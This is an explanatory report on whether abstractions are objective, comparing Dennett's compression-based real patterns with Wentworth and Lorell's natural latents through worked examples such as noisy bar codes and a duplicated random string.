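# Natural abstractions and real patterns as tests of objective abstraction

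## The question and the two tests

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps some information about it and discards the rest. "Temperature", for example, keeps a single number about a gas and drops the position and speed of every molecule. Philosophers have long argued over whether concepts like "temperature" and "tree" belong to the world or only to the people who use them. AI researchers have recently taken up the same question because it bears on whether an AI system's concepts will translate into human ones. Two research traditions each offer a mathematical test.

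The older tradition concerns real patterns. Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) tied a pattern's reality to whether it allows a shorter description of some data, and the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross built a general metaphysics of science on that idea in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). The debate is still active. Tyler Millhouse, who co-edited a volume on it for MIT Press, explains in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026) that the idea is meant to cover much of what scientists study, from species and star clusters to markets and mental states.

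The natural abstraction tradition grew out of work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Its current form comes from *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), which asks whether an observer can recover the same information from separate parts of the world, and whether that information accounts for everything the parts have in common.

### Same predictions, different concepts

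Suppose two psychologists give the same set of tests to the same pupils. One explains the scores by verbal ability, v, and mathematical ability, m. The other explains them by general ability, g = (v + m)/√2, and a lean towards words over numbers, t = (v − m)/√2. If v and m are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then so do g and t. With suitable weights on the tests, the two models give the same probability to every possible set of scores, so no result can favour either model. Wentworth and Lorell list the choice between models of this kind, called factor models, among the scientific decisions that still lack a rigorous justification.

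The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine stated the difficulty in general terms in 1975: any scientific theory may have a rival that contradicts it but agrees with it about every observation. If so, we cannot tell from observation alone which theory has the right concepts.

Quine counted a theory as a genuine rival to another only if the two cannot be reconciled by rewriting the terms of one as formulas in the other's vocabulary. *Quine’s Underdetermination Thesis* (Johannesson, 2022) quotes the example of a physicist who swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory. The new version contradicts the old one on paper, but they differ only in terminology. Quine left it open whether genuine rivals always exist. Johannesson shows that they do for a large class of theories, roughly those that are consistent, have axioms a mechanical procedure can list, and posit infinitely many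 unobserved entities.

By that standard the two psychologists seem to hold the same theory, since each can calculate the other's pair of quantities. But the translation requires both quantities. Someone who knows only a pupil's verbal ability cannot work out the pupil's general ability. So the question about individual concepts remains even when complete theories translate perfectly, and both traditions are concerned with individual concepts.

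What would make general ability a more objective concept than verbal ability, or the reverse? A natural answer is that the more objective concept depends less on who is looking. McAllister's *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026), a chapter in the MIT Press volume, requires that a criterion for picking out the patterns that reflect structures in the world not assume in advance which structures the world contains. The criterion also must not rest on the choices, interests or conventions of the people who apply it. A rule that admits only patterns with less than 10% noise fails because the 10% threshold is a convention. McAllister believes that every criterion the real-patterns authors have offered also fails.

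Dennett asked for less. He defines a pattern as a candidate for recognition, which gives it a "loose but unbreakable link to observers". Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, emphasizes instead that a real object shows up in more than one kind of measurement and in more than one domain, as temperature does. He also holds that what exists depends on scale. For example, a few particles in a vast volume do not make up an ideal gas. This dependence on scale does not seem to threaten objectivity, since the particles are not a gas for any observer.

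### Measuring information

Both tests need a way to count information, and they draw on two different theories of it.

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory measures uncertainty about a variable X by its entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is the average number of bits needed to report its value with an ideal code. The suit of a card from a shuffled pack has four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after one learns X. A player who learns that the card is red still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the suit. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X, so the card's colour carries 1 bit of information about its suit.

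A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that is not observed directly. A doctor who sees a fever and a cough may explain both by an infection, which is then a latent variable in the doctor's model. The psychologists' v, m, g and t are also latent variables.

The other theory, which Andrey Kolmogorov and others developed in the 1960s, deals with individual objects. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(S), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, compare two strings of a million binary digits. One repeats "01" half a million times, and a one-line program can print it. The other records a million tosses of a fair coin, and no program much shorter than the string itself can print it.

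This theory has its own versions of Shannon's quantities. K(S|T) is the length of the shortest program that outputs S given T as input. For example, a file of general statistics about speech will often shorten the program that reproduces a recorded conversation. The reduction in length, K(S) − K(S|T), is the algorithmic mutual information between the two strings.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) illustrates how far apart the two theories can be. A source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however complex the text of each message is. This is because entropy depends on the source's probabilities, whereas Kolmogorov complexity depends on the text itself. Kolmogorov thought that entropy suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but saw no clear way to apply it to a novel. Still, in suitable settings, the expected Kolmogorov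 complexity of a source's output matches the source's entropy.

The tests differ in the same way. The compression test takes a dataset as input, while the natural latent test takes a probability distribution over observations, which has to come from some observer's model. Wentworth and Lorell deal with this by considering two agents who already make the same predictions about the observations.

### The two tests

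Under the compression test, a pattern in some data is real if a description that uses the pattern is shorter than an item-by-item list of the data.

Ladyman and Ross add two requirements to this minimal form of Dennett's criterion. They require a real pattern to be projectible, meaning roughly that it supports predictions about cases nobody has yet observed. They also require it to be indispensable, meaning that it captures information about the data that no simpler pattern captures.

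The natural latent test starts with the world divided into parts. Let X₁ and X₂ be the observations of two parts, and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ must meet two conditions.

The first, mediation, requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. With two parts, the approximate version allows X₁ and X₂ to share up to ε bits of information given Λ, for some small ε.

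The redundancy condition requires that each part alone be enough to work out Λ, up to a small remaining uncertainty:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each i

In the exact case, ε is zero and Λ is both a function of X₁ and a function of X₂. A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both the mediation and redundancy conditions, exactly or approximately.

Examples from Wentworth and Lorell show that a variable can meet one condition without meeting the other. Rolls of a die with an unknown bias are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them, but a single roll provides very little information about it. If 1,000 rolls are treated as two batches of 500, each batch gives nearly the same estimate, and the bias, rounded slightly, comes close to satisfying both conditions. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph meets the redundancy condition because almost any small patch of the frame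 shows it. It need not mediate between patches, though, because neighbouring patches may also share a shadow or a scratch. Their standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, with well-separated chunks of the gas as the parts.

Many sets of observations have no natural latent, not even an approximate one. Others have only a trivial one. If the parts are already independent, any constant satisfies both conditions. These two conditions were chosen because they guarantee translation between agents who make the same predictions but use different latent variables.

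### Three meanings of "redundancy"

Both literatures use the word "redundancy", and they use it for three different things.

Suñé and Martínez write that a patterned string contains redundancies, meaning repetition or other regularity that a compression program can exploit. Below, "compressibility" refers to this regularity. It is a property of a whole dataset and can be assessed without first dividing the data into parts.

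For Wentworth and Lorell, redundancy means that an observer can recover a latent variable from each part separately. "Redundancy condition" has this meaning below. The condition is undefined until someone specifies the parts.

Suñé and Martínez state Ladyman and Ross's "non-redundancy" principle as a rule to accept all and only the patterns required to reconstruct the data in full. A pattern is redundant if a scientist could drop it without losing any information about the data. Below, "indispensability" refers to this requirement, and a "dispensable" pattern is one that fails it.

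Two copies of the same newspaper illustrate all three. A file containing the text of both copies is compressible because a program can store the text once and print it twice. The headline meets the redundancy condition because a reader can get it from either copy. A note that gives the headline and a random telephone number helps to describe the newspapers, but it is dispensable because the headline alone helps just as much and is shorter.

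*Information Distance* (2010) reports that two objects x and y can have a great deal of mutual information but very little common information. It counts a string as common information only if a short program can produce it from x and another short program can produce it from y. High mutual information between two parts is therefore not by itself evidence that any latent variable meets the redundancy condition.

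### What an observer can change

A concept is observer-independent if it stays the same when the observer changes. Observers can differ in several ways, and a concept might stay the same across some of these differences but not others, so it helps to list the differences separately.

- Coding language. One programmer writes the shortest description in Python and another in JavaScript. Suñé and Martínez point out that the two lengths differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. For a million digits the constant hardly matters, but for a very short string it could decide the result. There is also the problem of a contrived language with some random dataset built into it, which would make that dataset look compressible. The usual answer is to insist on a small, simple reference machine.

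- Tolerated error. Some observers want every digit back and others accept a description with mistakes in it. In the natural latent test the tolerance is ε. Rounding the bias of the die more coarsely makes it easier to recover from each batch of rolls, but it also leaves more of what the batches share unexplained, so the choice of tolerance can affect which latent variable passes.

- Division into parts. Two thermometers in a room each reveal its temperature. An observer could record the same readings as their average and their difference, and would lose nothing by it, but the difference says almost nothing about the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell assume that their two agents can agree on some division. They usually picture the parts as separate in space or time, although the mathematics does not require it.

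- Senses. Bees see ultraviolet markings on petals that people miss. Dennett accepts that creatures with other sense organs might readily perceive patterns that humans cannot, and adds that those patterns "would be there all along". For the natural latent test, different senses may mean different observations X₁ and X₂ to begin with.

- Goals. McAllister describes how botanists find several patterns in measurements of photosynthesis in evergreen conifers: a daily cycle, changes over a few days, and a seasonal cycle. They attribute each to a different process in the tree. A botanist who studies the seasonal cycle can treat the daily one as noise, while a colleague with another project does the opposite.

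The cases below range from a bar code with specks of noise to neural networks trained by separate teams. This report applies the tests to each case under as many of these five changes as the case's details allow.

### Objectivity and convergence

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that a wide variety of minds in the same environment will come to use approximately the same abstractions. It answers the question of whether different minds will arrive at a concept, which is separate from the question of whether the concept is objective.

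Minds can agree for reasons that have little to do with the structure of what they observe. People in many cultures have grouped the bright stars of Orion into one figure because they share a vantage point and a visual system. Some of those stars lie hundreds of light-years behind others, and the figure would not be recognizable from another part of the galaxy. Minds can also miss a pattern that exists. A mind that sees only the digits produced by a computer's pseudo-random number generator may never find a pattern in them. Yet the generator is a short program, so a long stretch of its output is highly compressible and has a pattern by Dennett's criterion, which applies "whether or not anyone can concoct" the shorter description.

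Wentworth and Lorell keep the two questions apart. Their formal work concerns what one agent can guarantee about another agent's concepts. They take it as an observed fact that concepts converge to a high degree, citing, among other evidence, how easily babies learn new words from a handful of examples. They suggest, but do not prove, that this happens because a system that has to predict some observations from others through a narrow channel will tend to carry only the information the observations share. This claim about the pressures on a learner needs evidence from actual learners, since a definition of natural latents cannot establish it. Such evidence is hard to interpret. If two networks learn the same concept from the same photographs, the reason may be that the photographs would lead almost any learner to it, or that engineers gave the networks nearly the same design.

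## Noisy bar codes and the choice of what counts as noise

Dennett introduces his criterion with six printed frames, each a grid of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along each row, making a pattern of five black bars separated by white ones that Dennett calls "bar code". The program also flipped the colour of some dots at random, 25% of them in frames A and C. Brons (2019) redrew the frames in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* and gives the extremes as 1% in frame D and 50% in frame F. The bars in D are almost perfect, and those in A are speckled but easy to see. In F they are gone, because a dot that flips half the time is as likely to be black in a white bar as in a black one.

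Frame A has about 225 dots of the wrong colour. To decide whether it still contains bar code, Dennett asks how many bits it takes to send the frame to someone else.

### Counting the bits

The least efficient message is the bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits for any frame. The alternative is to name the pattern and list the exceptions. Dennett does not calculate the length of such a message, but a rough estimate might allow 50 bits for the bar-code rule and 10 bits for the number of exceptions. Each exception then needs an address between 1 and 900, which takes another 10 bits. Frame D has 9 exceptions, so its message takes 50 + 10 + 9 × 10 = 150 bits, a sixth of the length of the bit map.

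With this method, the description stops being shorter than the bit map at 84 exceptions, or just over 9% noise. Frame A would take 2,310 bits, far more than the bit map. But Dennett's criterion depends on whether any shorter description exists, and there is a shorter way to list exceptions. The sender and receiver can agree in advance on a numbered catalogue of all the ways to choose k dots out of 900. The sender then transmits one number, which takes log₂ C(900, k) bits, where C(900, k) is the number of entries in the catalogue. For 225 exceptions, that is about 725 bits, which brings the whole message to about 785 bits.

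| Frame | Noise | Exceptions | Bit map | Pattern and addresses | Pattern and catalogue number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 900 | 150 | 130 |
| A | 25% | 225 | 900 | 2,310 | 785 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 4,560 | 955 |

With the catalogue, the saving lasts until about 36% noise. The exact point depends on the 50 bits allowed for the rule, and therefore on the coding language, which matters for a dataset this small. In a larger frame, the fixed part of the description is spread over more dots, and the number of bits per dot approaches the entropy of the noise, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the noise rate. This is less than 1 bit unless p is exactly 50%. A large enough frame with 49% noise would therefore still contain bar code by Dennett's criterion, although nobody could see it.

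Ordinary image files behave similarly. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a test in which Millhouse compressed six 65 KB checkerboard images. The cleanest shrank to 1 KB. The others, in order of increasing noise, came to 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

One could cheat by naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter. Dennett replies that a description has to belong to a general system that could name every possible 900-dot frame. Names in such a system would need up to 900 bits, so they would save nothing.

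### Which dots are the noise?

In the exact message for frame A, about 725 of the 785 bits describe specks, and many people would not want to include those bits. Dennett describes three attitudes. Someone who needs an exact copy sends "bar code" with the full list of exceptions. Someone who cares how much noise there is, but not where it falls, sends "bar code with 25% noise", and for that person A and C show the same pattern. A third person ignores the noise and just sends "bar code".

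*The Ontology of Compositeness Within Quantum Field Theory* (2023) treats this dependence on tolerated error as a reason for doubt. Using noisy checkerboards instead of bars, it concludes that whether the checkerboard is real depends on the margin of error one wants from a theory, and that a fundamental theory, which should have no margin of error, would leave the checkerboard out. This seems to be wrong, at least for the frames, because a sender who tolerates no errors still saves about 115 bits on frame A by mentioning the bars.

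Brons argues that Dennett's bar code analogy only works if we ignore how the frames were made and treat them as given, with bar code as an idealization that we find in them. The history of a frame could perhaps settle which dots are noise, since Dennett's program printed clean bars and then added noise to them. That makes the noise like static on a telephone line, which disturbs a signal that was clean when it was sent. Brons contrasts this with the hiss on a sound recording, which is there from the start, so no clean version of the recording ever existed.

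Dennett supports that reading with another set of frames, which he made almost in reverse. He scattered black dots so that they clustered around five evenly spaced positions, with no edges. He then repeatedly placed a small window at random on the frame and changed the dots inside it to the majority colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges gradually appeared. A careful viewer can distinguish these frames from the earlier ones because their edges are more often a column out of place. Dennett thinks it can still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both sets as bar code.

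### Jones and Brown

Dennett then imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the colour of the next dot in a series. Jones bets on a simple pattern like bar code and allows for many errors. Brown has found a regularity in the dots that Jones treats as noise. Brown's rule is much more complicated, but it is wrong only about 5% of the time. Both get rich, but Brown says Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones answers that an illusion would not make him money, and that a simple rule leaves him time to place more bets.

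If Jones and Brown had to transmit every dot exactly, one of them would usually need a shorter message. Suppose Jones is wrong about 25% of the dots. For 900 dots, a record of Jones's errors takes about 730 bits and a record of Brown's takes about 260, so Brown's message is shorter unless Brown's rule takes at least 470 more bits to state than Jones's. As more dots arrive, the gap between the error records grows, but the rules stay the same length.

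Statisticians call this method the minimum description length principle. The best model is the one with the smallest sum of its own length and the length of the data given the model. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, illustrates it with the string 0110111001101110. The rule "repeat 01" takes 2 bits and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12. The rule "repeat 01101111" takes 8 bits and gets two wrong, for a total of 10, so it is the better model. For simplicity, Gładziejewski counts 1 bit for each error and none for its location. If each error instead takes the 4 bits needed to locate it among sixteen digits, the totals become 42 and 16. The longer rule is still better than the shorter one, but it no longer saves anything over copying out the string, which also takes 16 bits.

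Under Dennett's criterion, though, a description only has to be shorter than the bit map, not the shortest possible, and both Jones and Brown can have one that is. People who place bets also don't need to reproduce every dot. They can reasonably weigh how quickly they can apply a rule against how much they will lose from its mistakes. Dennett adds that people seldom make this choice deliberately, since evolution and culture have mostly built it into their senses and habits.

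Dennett's other version of the story is harder to resolve. Jones and Brown now try to predict a person, Ella, by attributing beliefs and desires to her. Their accounts agree on most points but sometimes lead to different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. If she does, as Brown predicted and Jones did not, Jones can put the failure down to noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting what Ella would order for dinner. Dennett supposes that both have good long-run records and that neither can learn anything from the failures. A third person who used both accounts could be more confident where they agreed, but would have no reason to favour either where they differed. In such a case, Dennett writes, "The choice of a pattern would indeed be up to the observer".

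Both patterns still count as real because observers can choose between patterns but cannot make a useless one compress the data or win bets. Dennett contrasts them with astrology, which also offers an elaborate system of patterns. He says people have got rich by selling those patterns to others, but never by betting on them. Gładziejewski similarly holds that observers do not control how well a short program describes the data, but that their goals and limitations determine the best balance between lost detail, predictive accuracy and effort.

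A mathematical result reduces the freedom to choose what counts as noise. In *Computational Mechanics* (2001), Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield argue that patterns with noise are best studied in ensembles, meaning the whole range of data a source might produce together with the probabilities. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a book by Dennett, reports that among the models of an ensemble that predict as well as possible, the smallest is unique, apart from some cases of probability zero. Two observers who insisted on the best possible predictions would therefore have the same minimal model available. The theorem does not cover Jones, who gives up some accuracy to save effort.

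Dennett's second example, the Game of Life, has no random noise. The mathematician John Conway invented the game, which runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. A glider is a shape of five cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who tracks gliders can forecast the grid with far less work than someone who computes every cell, but will be wrong when debris breaks a glider. Since the rule of the game is exact, these errors come entirely from choosing a simpler description.

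### Any pattern, at some level of noise

McAllister objects that patterns are too easy to find. Any dataset equals any pattern of the same length plus a remainder. Someone could draw a cat in 900 dots, lay it over frame A and mark the places where the two differ. The cat and the marks together reproduce frame A exactly, so the frame contains a cat at some level of noise, probably close to 50%.

Scientists also divide one dataset in many ways, as the botanists did with photosynthesis in conifers. McAllister gives the height of the sea as another example. One pattern is the bulge at the equator, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. Uneven gravity adds broad hills and valleys to this, which put the sea around Iceland some 150 metres higher than the sea around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents and winds add smaller variations. Data that one field discards can also be useful to another.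 Astronomers studying the spectra of stars disregarded the lines that ozone in the atmosphere had added, but in 2005 Elizabeth Griffin used those lines to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. McAllister concludes that no level of noise separates the real patterns from the rest, so all of them are real.

The compression criterion excludes the cat, because a drawing that differs from the frame at about half the dots saves no bits. This cutoff comes from comparing two description lengths, not from a convention such as "less than 10% noise". Lucky matches are also rare, because there are too few short messages to cover more than a small fraction of frames. Fewer than one in a million random frames have any description that saves 21 bits or more, whereas the bar code description saves about 115 bits on frame A.

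McAllister has a separate argument against compression. Suppose something in the world causes pattern P, while nothing causes pattern Q. Changing the other causes at work could produce a new dataset that Q happens to compress better than P does. The criterion would then favour Q, even though the cause of P was still operating. Frame F is a similar case, because the program laid down the bars as usual but the flipping left no trace of them. Dennett accepts the consequence, since he thinks there is something self-contradictory about an "indiscernible pattern". For him a pattern exists in some data, so changing the data can remove it. McAllister wants patterns to serve as evidence of what the world contains, and he seems right that the best compression of a single dataset is not a reliable guide to that.

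### Does a simple interpretation settle it?

Millhouse proposed a stricter criterion in *Really Real Patterns* (2021), partly because he doubts that high-level models are always compressions of low-level data. Saying that a system contains a pattern requires an interpretation that links states of the system to states of the pattern. Millhouse requires that a short program be able to compute a faithful interpretation. The Santa Fe Institute's summary says that a pattern is less likely to be real if it can be found only through a complicated interpretation. Geometry Matters quotes the further explanation that interpretations tend to be simpler when they group together physical states that are similar to one another and different from those in other groups.

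This handles the cat example well. A program can find the bar code in frame A just by reporting the majority colour in each block of ten columns. A program that turns frame A into the cat has to list several hundred dots to change. A shorter program can print the cat whatever frame it receives, but it is not a faithful interpretation of anything, because its output does not depend on the frame.

A fairly short program can find Jones's pattern in the dots. Finding Brown's takes a somewhat longer one, so Jones's interpretation is simpler, but Brown's pattern fits better. Millhouse's requirement does not determine how much extra length a gain in accuracy is worth. It also makes a pattern's reality a matter of degree, so anyone who wants a yes or no answer about whether a pattern is real must pick a cutoff, which McAllister would reject as a convention. The requirement therefore narrows the observer's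 choice considerably but does not remove it.

### What the patches of a bar share

The redundancy condition offers a different way to separate the bars from the specks. The application that follows is this report's own.

The natural latent test needs probabilities, but in Dennett's frames the first bar is always black, so someone who knows the pattern has nothing to infer. Suppose instead that a coin toss determines the colour of each bar, and the printer then flips each dot with a probability of 25%. A bar of 10 × 10 dots can be divided into four patches of 5 × 5, and the latent variable Λ is the bar's colour before any dots are flipped.

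The mediation condition holds exactly because, given the bar's colour, the specks in one patch carry no information about the specks in another. The redundancy condition holds approximately. The majority colour in a patch of 25 dots is the bar's colour about 299 times out of 300, and looking at a patch reduces the average uncertainty about the bar's colour from 1 bit to about 0.015 bits. So the colour is an approximate natural latent over the patches.

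The natural latent cannot include the positions of the specks, because no patch reveals where the specks in the other patches are. An observer therefore does not have to decide that the specks are unimportant, whereas someone who just sends "bar code" does. In this respect, the natural latent test leaves less to the observer than Dennett's criterion does.

The observer still has to choose a tolerance, ε, and a way to divide the bar code into parts. At 40% noise, the majority colour of a patch is wrong about 15% of the time, and whether the bar's colour qualifies as a natural abstraction depends on ε. If each dot counts as a separate part, the colour falls far short even at 25% noise, because seeing one dot leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the bar's colour. Larger patches reduce this uncertainty at any noise rate below 50%. At 50%, the colour cannot be inferred from a patch of any size,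 and compression also stops working in very large frames.

The test does not settle the dispute between Jones and Brown either. Suppose the specks follow a hidden rule with a setting that the printer picks afresh for each bar, and the setting can be worked out from any one patch. In Brown's model, the patches share this setting as well as their colour, so colour alone no longer mediates between them, and the natural latent is the colour together with the setting. Jones's model treats the specks as random, so its natural latent is still the colour alone. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee of translation does not cover this case, because it applies to agents who make the same predictions, and Jones and Brown make different ones.

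## A random string written twice

In Dennett's frames, noise made it hard to say how much of the data belonged to the pattern. The same difficulty arises without noise if the pattern has pieces, as Suñé and Martínez show with an artificial dataset. They take three random strings of binary digits, A1, A2 and A3, each 200 MB long, and join them into a 600 MB string, A. The dataset, D, is A written twice, so it is 1,200 MB long.

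Because A is random, no program much shorter than 600 MB can print it. A program that stores A and prints it twice is therefore close to the shortest description of D, and K(D) ≈ 600 MB. D compresses to half its length, so it has a pattern by Dennett's criterion. But the criterion doesn't determine what the pattern is. It could be A, each of A's three pieces, or just the fact that the second half of the file repeats the first.

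A standard method in algorithmic information theory would identify only the repetition as a regularity in D. The method describes data in two steps, first specifying a set of strings that contains the data and then giving the data's position in a list of that set. In the best such description, the set captures the regularities and the position captures the noise. Suñé and Martínez do not apply the method to D, but the set would be "all 600 MB strings written twice", which a very short program can specify, and everything particular to A would count as noise.

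Suñé and Martínez think this method answers a different question from the one scientists usually ask, because it recovers all the regularities in a dataset at once, whereas scientists tend to study one at a time. Geneticists, for example, study stretches of DNA in which the letter C is unusually often followed by G, although knowing where these stretches lie is far from enough to reconstruct a genome. Patterns in science can also include accidental details. About a tenth of the genome of the worm *C. elegans* consists of regions where clusters of As and Ts recur roughly every ten letters. The spacing and the choice of letters may be partly accidental, but biologists who study the worm's genes cannot leave them out.

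So Suñé and Martínez want a definition that allows A1 to be a pattern in its own right. Someone who noticed that A1 occurs twice, but not that A2 and A3 do, could describe D in about 1,000 MB instead of 1,200.

### What makes a pattern indispensable

Ladyman and Ross's requirement of indispensability goes back to a contrast in Dennett's early work, which Aames (2021) explains in *Real Pattern Emergence*. We can predict a thermostat's behavior by supposing that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but we can predict it just as well without the beliefs and desires. A chess computer's next move is far harder, and perhaps impossible, to predict without thinking in terms of beliefs and goals.

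Indispensable for whom, though? Ladyman and Ross thought that Dennett had let the answer depend on how much error an observer tolerates, in which case almost any pattern is indispensable to somebody. They wanted a standard that did not depend on human abilities. In plain words, their definition says that a pattern is real if it meets three requirements:

- It supports predictions about cases that nobody has observed.
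- A model of it carries information about some data, in a more economical form than the bit map.
- No physically possible computer could work out those data in full from a simpler real pattern.

Ladyman and Ross measure economy by "logical depth", which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce something from its shortest program.

Critics have objected to the definition's reference to physically possible computers. Ladyman and Ross propose to calculate the least energy that a computation requires and ask whether that much is physically available. Aames objects that nobody knows the total energy of the universe, which may even be zero, and that using the energy of a smaller region, like the solar system, would be as arbitrary as using human abilities. McAllister objects that the definition relies on current physics to determine which computers are possible, when the definition is supposed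 to help us find out what the world contains.

Suñé and Martínez avoid this problem by replacing logical depth with Kolmogorov complexity and leaving out physical computers. For the strings in D, the change from depth to complexity makes little difference, because a computer can do nothing cleverer with a random string than print it digit by digit. In their version, P is a real pattern if there is a dataset D such that:

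- P carries information about D, so K(D|P) is less than K(D); and
- no string simpler than P is enough to reconstruct the whole of D.

### A padded pattern passes

The full string A passes this test. Given A as input, a program only has to join two copies of it, and Suñé and Martínez's code for this is about 54 bytes long. No simpler string can replace A, because A is incompressible.

A1 also passes. A program that receives A1 still has to contain A2 and A3, so K(D|A1) ≈ 400 MB, which is 200 MB less than K(D). A string simpler than A1 cannot reconstruct D, because D contains about 600 MB of information.

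The problem is a string Q made of A1 followed by another 200 MB of random digits that appear nowhere in D. A program can ignore the second half of Q and use only A1, so K(D|Q) is also about 400 MB. Q is 400 MB long, and no string of less than about 600 MB can reconstruct D. Q therefore passes, although its 200 MB of padding is useless for studying D. By the same reasoning, any string that carries some information about D and is simpler than D will pass.

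Suñé and Martínez's version leaves out the requirement that a pattern support predictions about unobserved cases. Restoring this requirement would not exclude Q, because anyone who has Q also has A1 and can make all the same predictions.

McAllister reads the definition in nearly the opposite way. He thinks it allows at most one real pattern per dataset, because if two patterns encode the same data, the more economical one disqualifies the other. This may be right for patterns that each encode the whole dataset. But on Suñé and Martínez's reading, a partial pattern like A1 counts as real unless a simpler string determines all of D, and none does.

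### The repair

A pattern should be dropped in favour of a shorter one only if the two carry the same information about D, not just the same amount. If we dropped the longer of any two patterns that carry information about D, we would discard A1 in favour of the first half of A2, which is shorter but carries different information. Information theorists have no agreed general method for separating out the information two patterns share, but Suñé and Martínez found that conditional complexity was enough for their purpose.

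They call a pattern Q dispensable for a dataset D if there is another pattern P such that:

K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q)

Someone who already has P gains nothing from Q, and P is simpler. A real pattern is one that carries information about some dataset and is not dispensable for that dataset.

Q now fails because A1 is 200 MB simpler than Q, and someone who has A1 needs another 400 MB to describe D whether or not they also have Q. A1 passes because any simpler string leaves more than 400 MB of D to describe, and adding A1 would reduce that amount.

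The same argument works for any string that has no padding, meaning that all of its content is information about D. So the repaired test admits A, A1, A2, A3, the first half of A1, and every third digit of A. A has about 10¹⁹ unbroken stretches, and nearly all of them are more than a few megabytes long.

This is more than Ladyman and Ross's indispensability principle seems to allow, since a full reconstruction of D requires only A. The pieces pass the repaired test because it drops a pattern only in favour of a simpler one, and A is more complex than its pieces. Suñé and Martínez are happy to count long pieces of A as real patterns, for the same reasons they wanted partial patterns. But it is hard to see how counting all the pieces could be compatible with the indispensability principle.

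The formal conditions have another consequence that Suñé and Martínez probably did not intend. Suppose the dataset is A, written once. It is random, so by Dennett's criterion it contains no pattern. Yet A1 reduces the description of A from 600 MB to 400 MB, and no simpler string makes A1 superfluous, so A1 meets the formal conditions. Suñé and Martínez do say that they reserve the word "pattern" for features that make a dataset compressible. That would exclude this case, but the formal conditions don't include that restriction.

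Their test also assumes that the aim is to recover every digit. Ladyman now describes the patterns that scientists find as lossy, meaning they allow only approximate or probabilistic reconstruction. If an observer accepted errors in 1% of the digits, a string of about 552 MB would be enough to reproduce D. Many different strings of that length would work equally well, so A would no longer be indispensable.

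### The two copies as two parts

Neither Suñé and Martínez nor Wentworth and Lorell compare their tests on the same data. The comparison below is original and derived from their definitions.

The natural latent test requires probabilities, so suppose fair coin tosses determined all 4.8 billion digits of A. Each digit then contributes 1 bit of entropy. Let X₁ be the first copy of A in the file and X₂ the second.

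A is an exact natural latent. An observer can read A with certainty from either copy, so it meets the redundancy condition. Once A is known, neither copy gives any further information about the other, so A also meets the mediation condition.

A1 also meets the redundancy condition, since it is the first third of each copy. But it does not mediate between the copies, because someone who knows only A1 can still learn A2 and A3 from one copy and use them to predict the other. Given A1, the copies still share 400 MB of information.

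Q fails both conditions. It leaves the same 400 MB unexplained as A1, and neither copy contains any trace of its padding. Adding 200 MB of padding to A gives a string that mediates, because it includes A, but an observer cannot recover the padding from the file.

| Candidate | Complexity (MB) | K(D) given the candidate (MB) | Original compression test | Repaired compression test | Unknown after reading one copy (MB) | Still shared by the copies given the candidate (MB) |
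|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | about 0 | passes | passes | 0 | 0 |
| A1 | 200 | 400 | passes | passes | 0 | 400 |
| Q (A1 with padding) | 400 | 400 | passes | fails | 200 | 400 |
| A with padding | 800 | about 0 | fails | fails | 200 | 0 |

A natural latent needs a value at or near zero in both of the last two columns, and only A has that. The redundancy condition rules out the candidates with padding, and the mediation condition rules out those that contain only part of A. The only other strings that would qualify are relabellings of A, such as A written backwards. Wentworth and Lorell prove this kind of uniqueness in general. It is easy to see here because the two copies are identical, so they still share whatever a candidate leaves out of A.

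So for this dataset, divided into these parts, the natural latent test gives one answer, while the repaired compression test gives an enormous number of answers. The natural latent test also disagrees with the two-step method of description, which treated the whole content of A as noise. The two-step method identifies what is regular about D compared with other possible files, whereas the natural latent test identifies what the two halves of this file have in common.

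### Dividing the file differently

Now suppose the observer divides D into its odd-numbered and even-numbered digits. Storage systems do something similar when they spread alternate pieces of a file over two disks.

Since A has an even number of digits, each digit of A falls in the same part both times. For example, if A were "abcd", then D would be "abcdabcd", with "acac" in the odd places and "bdbd" in the even ones. The two parts contain different digits of A, which are independent of one another, so the parts are independent too. The only natural latent is a constant, which carries no information. A itself is not a natural latent, because each part reveals only half of it.

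Adding one digit to A would reverse this result. If A were "abc", D would be "abcabc", with "acb" in the odd places and "bac" in the even ones. Each part would then contain all of A, so A would again be an exact natural latent.

Other divisions give yet more answers:

| Division of D | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| First copy and second copy | A |
| First 200 MB and the rest | A1 |
| First 400 MB and the rest | A1 and A2 together |
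| Odd-numbered and even-numbered digits | only a constant |
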